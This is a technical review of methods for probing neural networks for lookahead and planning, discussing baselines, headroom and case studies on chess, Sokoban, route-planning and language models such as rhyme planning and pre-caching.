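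Recurrent networks learn such procedures in practice. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with 128 hidden units to find the parity of lists of up to 64 nonzero numbers. Limited to one step, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could apply the same hidden layer repeatedly and the penalty for extra steps was small, the error fell below 5%. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), simple recurrent networks scored 100% on a parity test, while ordinary transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, scored about 50%.

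The same holds for tasks closer to game-playing. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly, so extra repetitions add no parameters. A network trained to find the parity of every prefix of a 32-bit string solved at most about 35% of 40-bit strings with roughly the number of repetitions used in training, and over 90% with more. It settled the early bits first and worked along the string. Networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes solved about half of the 13-by-13 ones, and over 70% after five extra repetitions. Extra repetitions also helped on harder chess puzzles.

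Very small networks can also carry out long chains of reasoning. *Less is More* (2025) solved hard Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly applying a network with 5 million parameters. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) compared two networks that reach their answers through repeated updates. On the boards that needed the longest chains of deduction, a network with 105,000 parameters, organised into 32 stages, solved 45%, while one with 1.1 million parameters solved 18%. The larger network used the same parameters on every board but took more updates on boards that needed longer chains, with a correlation of 0.85.

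Most probes in published work on lookahead have at most two hidden layers, so they can't run a long simulation one step at a time. A wide probe can sometimes do the same work in a single step, as the 81-parameter MLP does. But *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) proves that some very deep networks with only a handful of distinct parameters have no shallow equivalent of practical size, because the number of units required grows exponentially. Limiting both a probe's depth and its width therefore rules out many simulations, but not those with a shortcut, such as multiplying a puck's velocity by the number of steps. The risk that the probe runs the simulation itself is greater with decoders that have many layers, such as the transformers that Arghal and colleagues used to recover an agent's route.

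A researcher could penalize the probe for each step it takes. Graves added such a penalty to the training loss, but found that the results depended heavily on its size, which he had to choose by hand. Plotting accuracy against both width and number of steps avoids that choice. For chess, this would mean training recurrent probes of the same widths on the board and on the activations, and comparing how many steps each needs to reach the same accuracy. If one step on the activations predicted a future move as well as eight steps on the board, using the activations would save the probe about seven steps of computation. Schwarzschild and colleagues have already built the kind of recurrent network needed for the probe on the board.

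## What should a probe's score be compared with, and what have game-playing networks shown?

A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. An accuracy of 90% is unremarkable if the future move is an obvious recapture, but 40% may be impressive if only a strong player would find the move. Researchers therefore compare the score with a baseline, which is the score of a similar probe given a different input. The baselines they have used for games rule out different explanations for a probe's success.

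### Five baselines

The weakest baseline is chance, meaning random guesses or the most common answer every time. Beating it shows that the score doesn't only reflect how often each answer occurs. This matters in Sokoban, where the agent never pushes a box off most squares. The results of Bush and colleagues imply that about nine squares in ten had the label "never" for box pushes, so a probe that always answered "never" would be about 90% accurate. They scored their probes instead by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels with equal weight. A label's F1 combines precision (the share of squares the probe gives that label that actually have it) with recall (the share of squares with that label that the probe identifies). Always answering "never" would give a macro F1 of only about 0.19 out of 1.

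A stronger baseline is a probe on an untrained copy of the network, which has the same layers but random weights. If the probe on the trained network scores much higher, some of that score must come from what the network learned, rather than from its structure or the probe's own ability.

The third baseline gives the same kind of probe the raw input. It tests whether the answer was already easy to get from the board, provided that the probe receives every part of the board that could affect the activations.

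The fourth adds the network's chosen move to the raw input. The network computes its output from its last layers, so those layers must encode that move, which makes the moves that follow much easier to predict. If White's queen takes a defended pawn, Black will probably take the queen. A probe can learn this pattern and predict Black's reply even if the network never computed it.

The strongest of the five baselines gives the probe useful features of the present position. In chess, these might be which pieces attack which squares, which are undefended, and which are pinned, meaning they can't move without exposing their king. Only this baseline can rule out the possibility that the probe computes the future move from facts about the present.

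In the eight-junction example, network C passes every test except the last. An MLP probe with two hidden units can finish C's calculation but can't do all of it from the eight switches, and it would probably do badly on an untrained copy. Adding the network's output to the baseline doesn't help, because the heading after the first junction is just the first switch. Only a baseline that includes the half-parities, p and q, does as well as C. But p is both a fact about the present switches and the future change in the token's heading after four junctions, so a researcher who lists it only as a feature of the present has already assumed part of the answer.

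### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?* proposes placing each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a restricted set of information, which the researcher chooses in advance. The ceiling is the best score that it can reach from everything the network received. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

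(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of the paper's cases is scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The target was a statistic that depends on how much a gene's activity really varies from cell to cell. In one dataset, the amount of genetic material sequenced from each cell alone explained 60% of the variation in this statistic. A probe on scGPT's activations explained 81%, which was 57% of the headroom. In another dataset, the floor was 13% and the probe explained 57%, or 52% of the headroom. The two probe scores are 24 points apart, but scGPT added a similar share of the headroom in both datasets.

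The paper also sets a floor for Othello-GPT, using a predictor that is given which player placed each disc but ignores later flips. This predictor is 80% accurate. The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74% in this analysis, so it recovered −30% of the headroom. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% against a floor of 81%, recovering 92%, which is good evidence that the network computed the flips.

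The method needs a change before it can test for lookahead. The floor is normally the best score a predictor can get without some of the information. In chess and Sokoban, however, the board shows the full state, and a strong enough chess engine could predict most forced lines from it. That would raise the floor to the ceiling and leave no headroom. The researcher also has to limit the predictor's computation, as usable information does, or leave out the results of some computation, as the Othello floor leaves out the flips, and either choice affects the result.

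### A chess move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues trained the best-known probe for future moves on Leela. They count each side's move separately, so the "third move" is the player's second. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, delivering checkmate. The probe has to predict h4 from Leela's activations for the puzzle's starting position.

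They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and filtered them with the help of a much weaker chess network, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. A puzzle stayed in the dataset only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the solution.
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves.
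- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The last condition makes the opponent's reply predictable, and therefore the third move as well. About 22,500 puzzles remained, and 70% of them were used to train the probe.

The probe receives the target square of the first move, t, which is available from Leela's output. It gives every square y a probability of being the target of the third move:

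softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c]

Here h_y and h_t are each a list of 768 activations for one of the two squares. U and V are tables, with 49,152 weights in total, that compress the two lists to 32 numbers each. The dot means multiplying the compressed lists entry by entry and adding the results, and c is a learned bias. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will start from.

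Jenner and colleagues copied this form from Leela's attention heads, which use much the same calculation to set how strongly one square draws information from another. One head in layer 12 often links the first move's target square to the third move's. They chose 32 to match the size of Leela's heads, and found that other values worked about equally well.

The probe's accuracy at finding the third move's target square in Leela mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On an untrained copy of Leela, it reached 15%, compared with 1.6% for picking one of the 64 squares at random. Jenner and colleagues conclude that the probe can't be working out the square entirely by itself.

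### Could the chess probe be doing the last part of the work?

A bilinear probe can't find most of these moves from a randomly scrambled board, so Leela must have learned something that helps the probe. But the comparison doesn't show that Leela learned anything about the future.

Leela probably computes much about the present position. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads, out of 360, that mostly link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. A trained network can use heads like these to mark which pieces attack which squares. The untrained copy has nothing comparable, because although its input encodes which squares are one move apart for some type of piece, its random weights have not been trained to combine that information with the pieces on the board.

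Suppose Leela's activations mark which squares the player attacks, which the opponent defends and which are next to the opponent's king. The probe could learn that after a sacrifice the player's next move usually lands on an attacked, undefended square near the king. The filtering favours sacrifices, which makes such a rule more useful. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Jenner and colleagues report that their results were generally weaker in the other 17% of filtered puzzles.

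Nobody has measured how well such a rule would do on these puzzles, and the strength of the evidence depends on how well it would. If the ceiling is 100% and the floor is the untrained copy's score, the probe closes 91% of the gap between them. If the floor is instead the score that a probe could reach from good features of the present, the share would be 80% for a floor of 60%, and 47% for a floor of 85%.

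The weak network used for filtering provides better evidence for lookahead than the untrained copy does. Filtering kept only puzzles in which this network gives the third move at most 10% probability, even when it receives the position just before that move and doesn't have to look two turns ahead. The network has about eight times as many parameters as the target-square probe. It has also learned to play chess, so it presumably has some knowledge of attacks and captures. If this network can't find the move from the later position, a small probe trained on about 16,000 puzzles probably couldn't find it from a plain description of the earlier one.

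This argument has weaknesses too. Jenner and colleagues selected the puzzles because this network failed on them, and another network of the same size might solve more. The probe was also trained on puzzles of this kind, so it could exploit their peculiarities, which the weak network's training didn't specifically reward it for learning. A fairer test would train the same probe on the activations of the weak network, which has learned some chess but can't find these moves. A score near 92% would mean that the probe was working out the answer from fairly ordinary information about the position, while a score near 15% would make that explanation much less plausible.

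### Five and seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the probes to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both sides' moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because Leela seems to process these patterns differently. In one group, all five moves land on different squares.

The probes became less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, they did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained copy. Cruz concludes that Leela considers moves up to the seventh, partly because changing the activations for that move's square had a small effect on Leela's choice. The probe results add little support for this conclusion.

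A low score for the seventh move is also weak evidence that Leela fails to look that far ahead. Only about 2,200 puzzles were long enough, a tenth as many as in the original dataset. To keep even that many, Cruz dropped the condition that the opponent's reply be easy to predict and required Leela to be confident only about the first three moves. Some later moves in the labels may therefore be ones Leela would not have played, which would lower the highest score a probe could reach by an unknown amount.

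In the group with five different squares, the opponent's second reply (the fourth move) was harder to predict than the player's next move (the fifth), even though the fifth is further ahead. A possible reason is that Lichess puzzles guarantee a single winning move only for the player. The opponent may have several equally bad replies, and the player's best answer may be the same to all of them.

The scores on the untrained copy were also notably higher for the first and second moves than for later ones. Cruz suggests that common patterns in chess openings may be responsible. Another possibility is that the first two moves depend most directly on the pieces' current positions, which even random activations preserve to some extent. A probe's score on each move should therefore be compared with the baseline for that same move. If a probe scores 40% on both the second and fifth moves, it has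 probably found more in the network's activations for the fifth, where the baseline is lower.

### Sokoban, one square at a time

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the box-push labels and a second set of labels, which give the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto each square, if it ever does. They trained 160-weight probes that read a single square and 1,440-weight probes that read the 3-by-3 patch around it.

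For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board, which has seven numbers for each square. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores they report for each label.

| Target | Squares the probe reads | Raw board | Agent's layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box pushes | 3 by 3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
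| Agent's steps | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's steps | 3 by 3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The gaps are very large, but the comparison with a single square of the raw board is unfair, because a probe on that square receives only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The separate scores suggest that this probe learned to predict "right" whenever the square held a box. It never predicted "up", "down" or "left", and its "right" predictions were correct 27% of the time for both prediction targets. The agent will probably push the box in some direction, and will step onto the square in the same direction as it does so, which explains why the precision was identical.

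The agent's activations for one square can reflect much more than the square itself. Each layer combines the values for a square with those of its neighbours, the agent runs all three layers three times before every move, and its activations carry over from one move to the next. Information about a distant wall can therefore reach any square. A probe on these activations in effect reads a summary of the whole board, while its baseline receives only that square.

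Giving the baseline a 3-by-3 patch doubled its score. Bush and colleagues also tried 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 patches, which take 4,000 and 7,840 weights for a probe on the activations. The larger patches helped the baseline far more than the probes on the agent. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the agent stores its plan for each square in the activations for that square. But even with the larger patches, the baseline isn't strong enough to rule out the other explanations, because a 7-by-7 patch centered on a corner square covers only 16 of the board's 64 squares.

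The baselines were also all linear. A linear probe can check whether a single route is clear by adding up the obstacles on it, but it can't check whether at least one of two separate routes is clear. Suppose each route has two squares, and write 1 for a clear square and 0 for a blocked one. The answer should be yes for (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), and no for (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). Both pairs sum to (1,1,1,1), so no set of weights separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. Most of Sokoban's difficulty lies in choosing between routes. A better baseline would be a small nonlinear network that receives the whole board, perhaps a recurrent one like those that solve mazes.

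A probe on one square relies on the agent to bring in information from the rest of the board. The activations might hold the planned direction, or only facts about the present from which the probe can guess it well, such as which way the nearest free target lies and whether a wall is in the way. A baseline made of such facts would test this, but nobody has reported one. The probes did only slightly better when they had to predict whether the agent would push a box off a square or step onto it, without predicting the direction, so the direction was almost as easy to recover as whether the move would happen at all.

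The most convincing comparison in the study is between the agent's plans before and after extra computation. At the start of 1,000 levels, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. They applied the probes after each round, and the decoded plans became more accurate although the board had not changed. A fixed calculation from the board would have given the same result every time, so the improvement must come from the agent's own computation.

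This could still have explanations other than planning. The probes were trained on activations recorded after the third round of each step, so part of the rise may come from activations settling into the form the probes were trained on. The agent may also need several rounds to work out facts about the present, such as which squares it can reach. But the agent developed this ability early in training, in the same period that it began to solve more levels when given time to wait, as one would expect if the extra rounds were improving a plan.

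Taufeeque and colleagues' value probes, which probably count the squares that a similar Sokoban agent will step on, need a different baseline, a probe that receives only the decoded path. If that probe predicts the value equally well, the activations hold a path and the value probe does the adding up. The result could still be evidence of lookahead, because the path is about the future, but not of a stored value. An untrained network or the raw board would presumably do badly as a baseline, which might suggest that the network stores a separate estimate of its future reward even if it stores only the path.

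### An image model that draws chess moves

The most careful baselines so far come from Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They further trained an image-editing model on pictures of chess puzzles. The model receives a picture of the board, without rules or a list of pieces, and is trained to mark the best move by tinting one square blue and another red. Versions trained on a million puzzles marked the right move in 32% to 40% of new puzzles, depending on the training instructions.

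The model only has to draw its own next move, so the researchers tested whether its activations also predict the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They averaged the activations for each square into a list of 4,096 numbers and trained a linear probe, shared by all squares, to rank the squares by how likely each was to be part of the future move. They used 20,000 puzzles for training and 3,679 for the final test.

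If the opponent recaptures on the square where the player has just moved, the probe could succeed by detecting the move that the model is about to output. To rule out this shortcut, they excluded the first move's squares when testing the probe on the reply, and the squares of both earlier moves when testing it on the follow-up.

The table gives average precision, which is 100% if the right squares rank highest and falls as they rank lower. The board description lists the pieces in a 15-by-15 window around each square, which covers the whole board even from a corner.

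| What the probe receives | Opponent's reply | Player's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Description of the board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Description of the board and the correct first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Activations before the chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Activations after the chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

A probe on the trained activations scores 15.7 points higher on the reply than a baseline given only the board. More than half of that advantage disappears when the baseline also receives the first move. On the follow-up, the advantage is 9.1 points, and giving the baseline the first move removes 3.4 of them. A study that used only the board as its baseline would have greatly overstated what the model adds, especially for the reply.

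About 7 points remain for the reply and 6 for the follow-up, both well outside the margin of error. The baseline had the advantage of always receiving the correct first move, while the model often drew a wrong one. If the ceiling is 100%, these remainders are 12% and 10% of the possible gain over the baseline. The true ceiling is probably lower, which would make these shares larger.

Razlighi and colleagues did not report a baseline that combined the original model's activations with the first move. This baseline could change the result for the reply, where adding the move to the board description raised the score by 8.8 points. If adding it to the original activations helped as much, their score would reach 48.0%, and the trained model's advantage would disappear. The real figure could be lower, because the gains from the move and the activations may well overlap. For the follow-up, the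 same calculation gives only 42.4%, which leaves most of the advantage in place and makes the follow-up the stronger result.

Features of the current position could still explain both. The trained model usually drew legal moves, which required learning how the pieces move. The original model did not have this chess training, and a linear probe on a list of pieces can't tell whether a rook has a clear path to a square. After the training, the activations may just mark attacks and clear lines, which a linear probe could use to predict the next few moves a little better.

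In the same study, a simple rule that plays checkmate if possible, otherwise the best capture, and otherwise a check finds the right first move in 38% of the test puzzles. The rule would do worse on the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, because they removed the ones that a weak network could solve. Their probe also had to find the third move instead of the first. Even so, a probe with some elementary chess knowledge may be able to score well above the 15% from an untrained copy of Leela.

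### Networks that plan routes

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) used other trained networks for comparison. It studied the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Its three networks, AM, POMO and LEHD, build the trip one stop at a time. AM and POMO do most of their computation once, before the trip begins, and then choose each stop with a single layer. LEHD does little computation at the start but runs six layers at every step.

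The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each number of steps ahead. Each probe scores every unvisited stop from that stop's 128 activations and predicts that the network will visit the one with the highest score. The labels came from the route the network produced when it always took its top choice. For the next stop, the probes were almost perfect on all three networks. This is expected, because each network makes its choice by taking a weighted sum of the same activations.

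For the stop after that, the probe on LEHD was about 80% accurate, while accuracy on AM and POMO fell sharply. The difference lasted until four or five steps ahead. Askari and colleagues conclude that LEHD works out several stops in advance. They also found that changing the activations for later stops could shift LEHD's next choice. This is evidence that LEHD uses those activations to choose, which the probes could not show.

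AM and POMO are better comparisons than an untrained network because they have learned the same task and their activations describe the map usefully. But they do most of their computation before they take the current stop into account, whereas LEHD can relate every remaining stop to the current one in six successive layers. LEHD's activations may therefore contain better information about the present, such as which stops are nearby and in which direction. The researchers also tested the probes on cases where LEHD doesn't go to the nearest stop, to check that the probes weren't just picking that stop.

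The chosen move matters here as it does in chess. Once LEHD has chosen its next stop, the stop after that may often be the unvisited point closest to the chosen one. A probe could learn to predict that later stop from activations that reflect the next stop and the distances around it. The corresponding baseline would receive each remaining stop's distance from the current stop, the chosen next stop and the start.

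Another problem with comparing the networks directly is that each network's probe predicts different routes. AM and POMO follow a fairly rigid pattern: AM sweeps anticlockwise around its starting point and POMO clockwise, and both swing back and forth between the edge of the map and its interior. A simple predictor that knew this pattern might forecast their routes quite well, even though the linear probes could not. LEHD adapts more to the local arrangement of points, so a predictor based on distances might forecast its routes better than it forecasts those of AM and POMO. The low scores on AM and POMO are therefore not a suitable baseline for LEHD's 80%, which should be compared with a simple predictor's score on LEHD's own routes.

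## What have probes for future text shown in language models?

Much of what follows a passage of text is often predictable from the passage, whereas the next few moves in a chess game are rarely obvious from the position. A recipe that lists eggs will probably mention eggs again, and the answer to a multiple-choice question will probably contain one of the option letters. A language model also writes all the text that the probe has to predict, while a chess player makes only half the moves. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the words after it. A probe may therefore predict later words by reading the topic, or the word the model is about to write, and inferring what is likely to follow.

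### How much does the text so far give away?

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured this with stories. Four language models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels of later events from the story-writing model's activations at the end of each event. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the output of a separate text encoder that read only the story text up to that point.

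For at least the next four events, the probes on activations beat a constant guess based on how common each label was. They beat both versions of the text-only predictor only for the next event. The table gives average precision for that event, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probe on activations | Lead over label frequencies | Lead over the better text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
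| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

The text alone therefore accounts for 57% to 81% of the probe's lead over a baseline that uses only label frequencies. When the baseline includes the text, the apparent lookahead shrinks from four events to one. Even the remaining lead might exist only because the baseline's text encoder is weak. On the other hand, the models chose their words partly at random, so some later events were still undecided when the probe made its prediction.

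The range is also short when models write out their reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

A model's earlier output can make its later output easier to predict. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Llama and Qwen models generated series of random samples. As each model's earlier samples accumulated in its input, its activations explained more of the variation in future tokens, reaching nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen. The paper attributes this rise to the models increasingly following a plan. But if a model has fallen into a pattern, its future tokens can also be predicted from its earlier samples alone. A baseline that received only those samples would show how much of the rise comes from such patterns.

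### Preparation or by-product?

Activations can help predict later words even if the model did not prepare for them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes features that are useless for the next word so that it can use them for a later one. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next word also happen to be the most useful for later words. The paper compares these explanations using "myopic" training, which prevents errors on later words from shaping the activations at earlier ones. The results suggested that small models such as GPT-2 do little pre-caching and that larger models do more.

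*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds another explanation, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps late in a text may also appear earlier, where it has no use. In one of the paper's tasks, each series began with random tokens, followed by tokens drawn from whichever had been most frequent. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help to predict the random part, but linear probes could still recover it there. They recovered it less well when the researchers blocked pre-caching or gave the two parts of the series separate weights. A probe that found the most frequent token so far could predict the later tokens, although this information did not influence the model's prediction at the time.

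### Comparing codes instead of training a probe

*Internal Planning in Language Models* rejects supervised probes for two reasons. A powerful probe may learn the task itself, and a probe's error depends on how much the target varies. To illustrate the second problem, suppose x is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. One target is always 0, and another equals x half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given x predicts the first target perfectly and often gets the second wrong, even though x carries no information about the first and 1.66 bits about the second.

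This objection holds for raw error rates, but not for scores measured against a baseline. The constant target has no uncertainty to remove, so the probe gains 0 bits. On the other target, x reduces the uncertainty from 2.66 bits to 1, so the best probe gains 1.66 bits.

The paper also tried probes with two-layer MLPs on a model trained to write sentences in an artificial grammar. Each probe received the activations from every layer and every position in the opening of a sentence, which came to about 590,000 numbers for the longest openings. Some probes predicted a later token, and others predicted the model's final-layer activations at a later position. The token probes clearly beat chance only for the next token, and the activation probes had similar errors at every distance. The paper calls these results inconclusive and attributes them to the size of the inputs and targets. It adds that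 linear probes could not have extracted more, but a trained MLP can do worse than a linear probe, as happened with OpenVLA.

The paper's alternative uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses its input into a single code from a fixed list and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. One VQ-VAE assigned one of 256 codes to the activations for the whole prompt, and another assigned one of 64 codes to the final-layer activations that produced each token the model wrote. The researchers counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, calculated the mutual information between the two sets of codes, and divided it by the largest value in the same experiment. In tests with artificial labels, the method correctly ranked relationships by strength.

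On the grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value over ten tokens. It lasted longer in a path-finding task, where the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. When the route had two nodes between these endpoints, the prompt's code shared more information with the later node than with the earlier one. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal before it writes anything.

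Training the encoders without labels is an advantage because it doesn't reward them for solving the graph. But two codes can share information simply because both depend on the prompt. The codes could therefore be related even if the model finds the route only when it writes a later token, since it can still use the prompt then. In the eight-junction example, 256 codes are exactly enough to give each setting of the switches its own code. On network A, those codes would share the full bit with the final heading, although the network has only copied the switches. With 128 codes, if the encoder merged settings that differ only in the last switch, its codes would share no information with the final heading.

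How the researchers built the graphs could produce the apparent backward search. In the graphs with short routes, exactly two nodes connect to the goal, one on each of two correct routes, while at least four connect to the start. Node labels are drawn at random from a set of 26, so noting which labels appear beside the goal narrows the last node before it to two options, which gives 3.7 bits of information. Doing the same for the start gives at most 2.7 bits about the first node after it. The researchers acknowledge that the list of connections leaves less uncertainty about the later node.

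The same problem affects the paper's evidence that models consider alternatives. Each graph also contained decoy paths that never reach the goal. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model did not take as with a decoy, and 1.45 times as much when routes were longer. But the unused route ends beside the goal and the decoys don't, so a code that recorded only the goal's neighbours could also share more information with the unused route. Applying the method to an untrained network or directly to the list of connections would show how much of the effect comes from the prompt.

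### A rhyme eight tokens away

*Where's the Plan?* compares ordinary text with rhyming couplets, in which the first line restricts how the second can end. On ordinary text, its linear probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than the word-frequency baseline in any layer of the three models tested.

For the couplets, a model received a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and wrote the second. The probes predicted the last word of that second line from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. They did far better than the eight-token probes on ordinary text. They also did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, and in Gemma-3 models the advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. These figures are probably somewhat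 inflated, because the researchers reported the layer with the largest advantage. *Why2Speak* avoids this problem by choosing each probe's layer without using the test data.

Ordinary text is a weak baseline for this task because its words rarely limit the eighth word ahead as narrowly as a rhyme word does. A probe that can tell from the line break that the first line ended in "fright" could learn that the model often ends the next line with "night". The paper acknowledges that the model may collect information about the rhyme word at the line break without using it there.

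The researchers therefore tried changing the activations. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fear", saved the activations at the line break, and inserted them while the model was continuing from the line ending in "fright". They counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each.

In Gemma-3-27B, inserting activations at a single layer produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, replacing the line break's activations in all layers produced it at most 7% of the time, even in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the probes at the line break had worked well. In those two models, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme about 75% of the time. They seem to use information from that word when they generate the rhyme, so the probes had found information at the line break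 that the models did not rely on.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depends on the model's activations at the last word of the first line until around layer 30, and on its activations at the line break after that. The researchers traced this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

This is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses information stored at the line break. But the researchers counted any word with the right sound, so the line break may hold the sound the ending needs rather than a word the model has already chosen. The stored information would count as lookahead only if it also influenced the words before the rhyme, and this measure ignores those words.

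### Reading the inputs instead of the result

Researchers also use probes to test whether a model has worked out part of an answer before writing it. They usually probe the last token of the question. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that the result is ambiguous whether the probe succeeds or fails at that token.

Merin took maths word problems and made ten copies of each, differing only in the last digit of one number, so any difference in the later activations must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the ten copies' average activations from those of each copy, which removes what they have in common, and trained a linear probe to identify the digit from the remainder. This is called the minimal-pair probe, and it differs from a standard probe, which uses only one version of each question.

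The table gives accuracy at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would score 0.10. Single numbers in the first two columns are averages over layers, and ranges cover layers or repetitions. The Ouro models run the same layers up to four times.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-question probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
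| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

The standard probes mostly missed the digit even though it was clearly present, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has not computed something. The minimal-pair probe can't replace the standard one for reading new prompts because it needs all ten versions of the question.

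Successful probes are ambiguous because every token that Merin varied could be decoded from the model's activations. In Ouro-1.4B, minimal-pair probes could identify a number in an irrelevant added sentence at least 96% of the time, and a colour word at least 99% of the time. So a probe that recovers the sum of two numbers may be decoding the two numbers and doing some of the addition itself.

Merin's first safeguard is a "copy ceiling", the accuracy of the same linear probe when it receives the input digits instead of activations. Only accuracy above this ceiling counts as evidence. The method requires a weak probe, since a large enough MLP would raise the ceiling to 100%.

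A probe can also exceed the ceiling if the network has mixed its inputs in some general way without calculating the sum. Merin tested for this by changing the operation, for instance from "gave her" to "took". A general mixture should make a + b and a − b about equally easy to read in both versions, but if the network computes a value, the one that matches the operation should be easier to read. In Ouro-1.4B, on problems with the answer a + b − c, the matching value was easier to read. After Merin removed the contributions of the inputs and the answer, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in addition problems and a − b explained 0.4%. In subtraction problems, the figures were 0.1% and 0.8%. But adding c back to the answer also gives a + b, so the network may never have computed the sum as a separate step. Replacing the part of the activations that encoded the sum changed the answer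 in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random part.

A value can also be readable at one position in the prompt and used at another. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. The model has to identify the country but never writes its name. From layer 12 onward, a simple readout identified the country at the last token of the prompt with at least 92% accuracy. But replacing all the activations at that token, at layers up to 20, with those for a city in another country had no effect on the answer. The same replacement at the city's name changed the answer in at least 82% of cases.

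Merin used a similar test on two-step arithmetic problems that the model answered directly. A probe at the end of the prompt could recover the first step's result up to 58% of the time. Merin then replaced the activations in every layer at all five positions between the first step's equation and the token just before the answer. In at most 0.3% of cases, the answer changed to the one expected if the model were using a stored intermediate result, compared with at least 88% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers. The model therefore doesn't seem to have carried the intermediate result forward as a separate value. In a further test, the same replacement changed the answer about 8% of the time, so the model may have carried a weak version of the final answer, or of the intermediate result combined with another number.

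### The option the model did not choose

In Sion's experiment with branching paths, Gemma-4-31B replied to each description with the letter of the better of two paths. The experiment tested whether a bilinear probe could identify the second state on the other path from the activations just before the reply. Because the reply never includes this state, the probe cannot succeed merely by predicting the model's output.

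Sion tested the probe on pairs of descriptions that had the same best choice but different unchosen paths. The probe had to pick the right state from six candidates in both descriptions, which random guessing would do about 2.8% of the time. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that received seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%. A probe score of 19%, compared only with chance, would have looked like strong evidence that the model represents unchosen paths.

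The probe's failure is weak evidence about the model, because the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt directly linked to the chosen action. It received a fixed code for each candidate's label. When Sion replaced these codes with the model's activations for each label, the score rose to about 69%. But only two states were possible at the second step, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could pick the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 82%, and no improvement to the probe could remove this shortcut.

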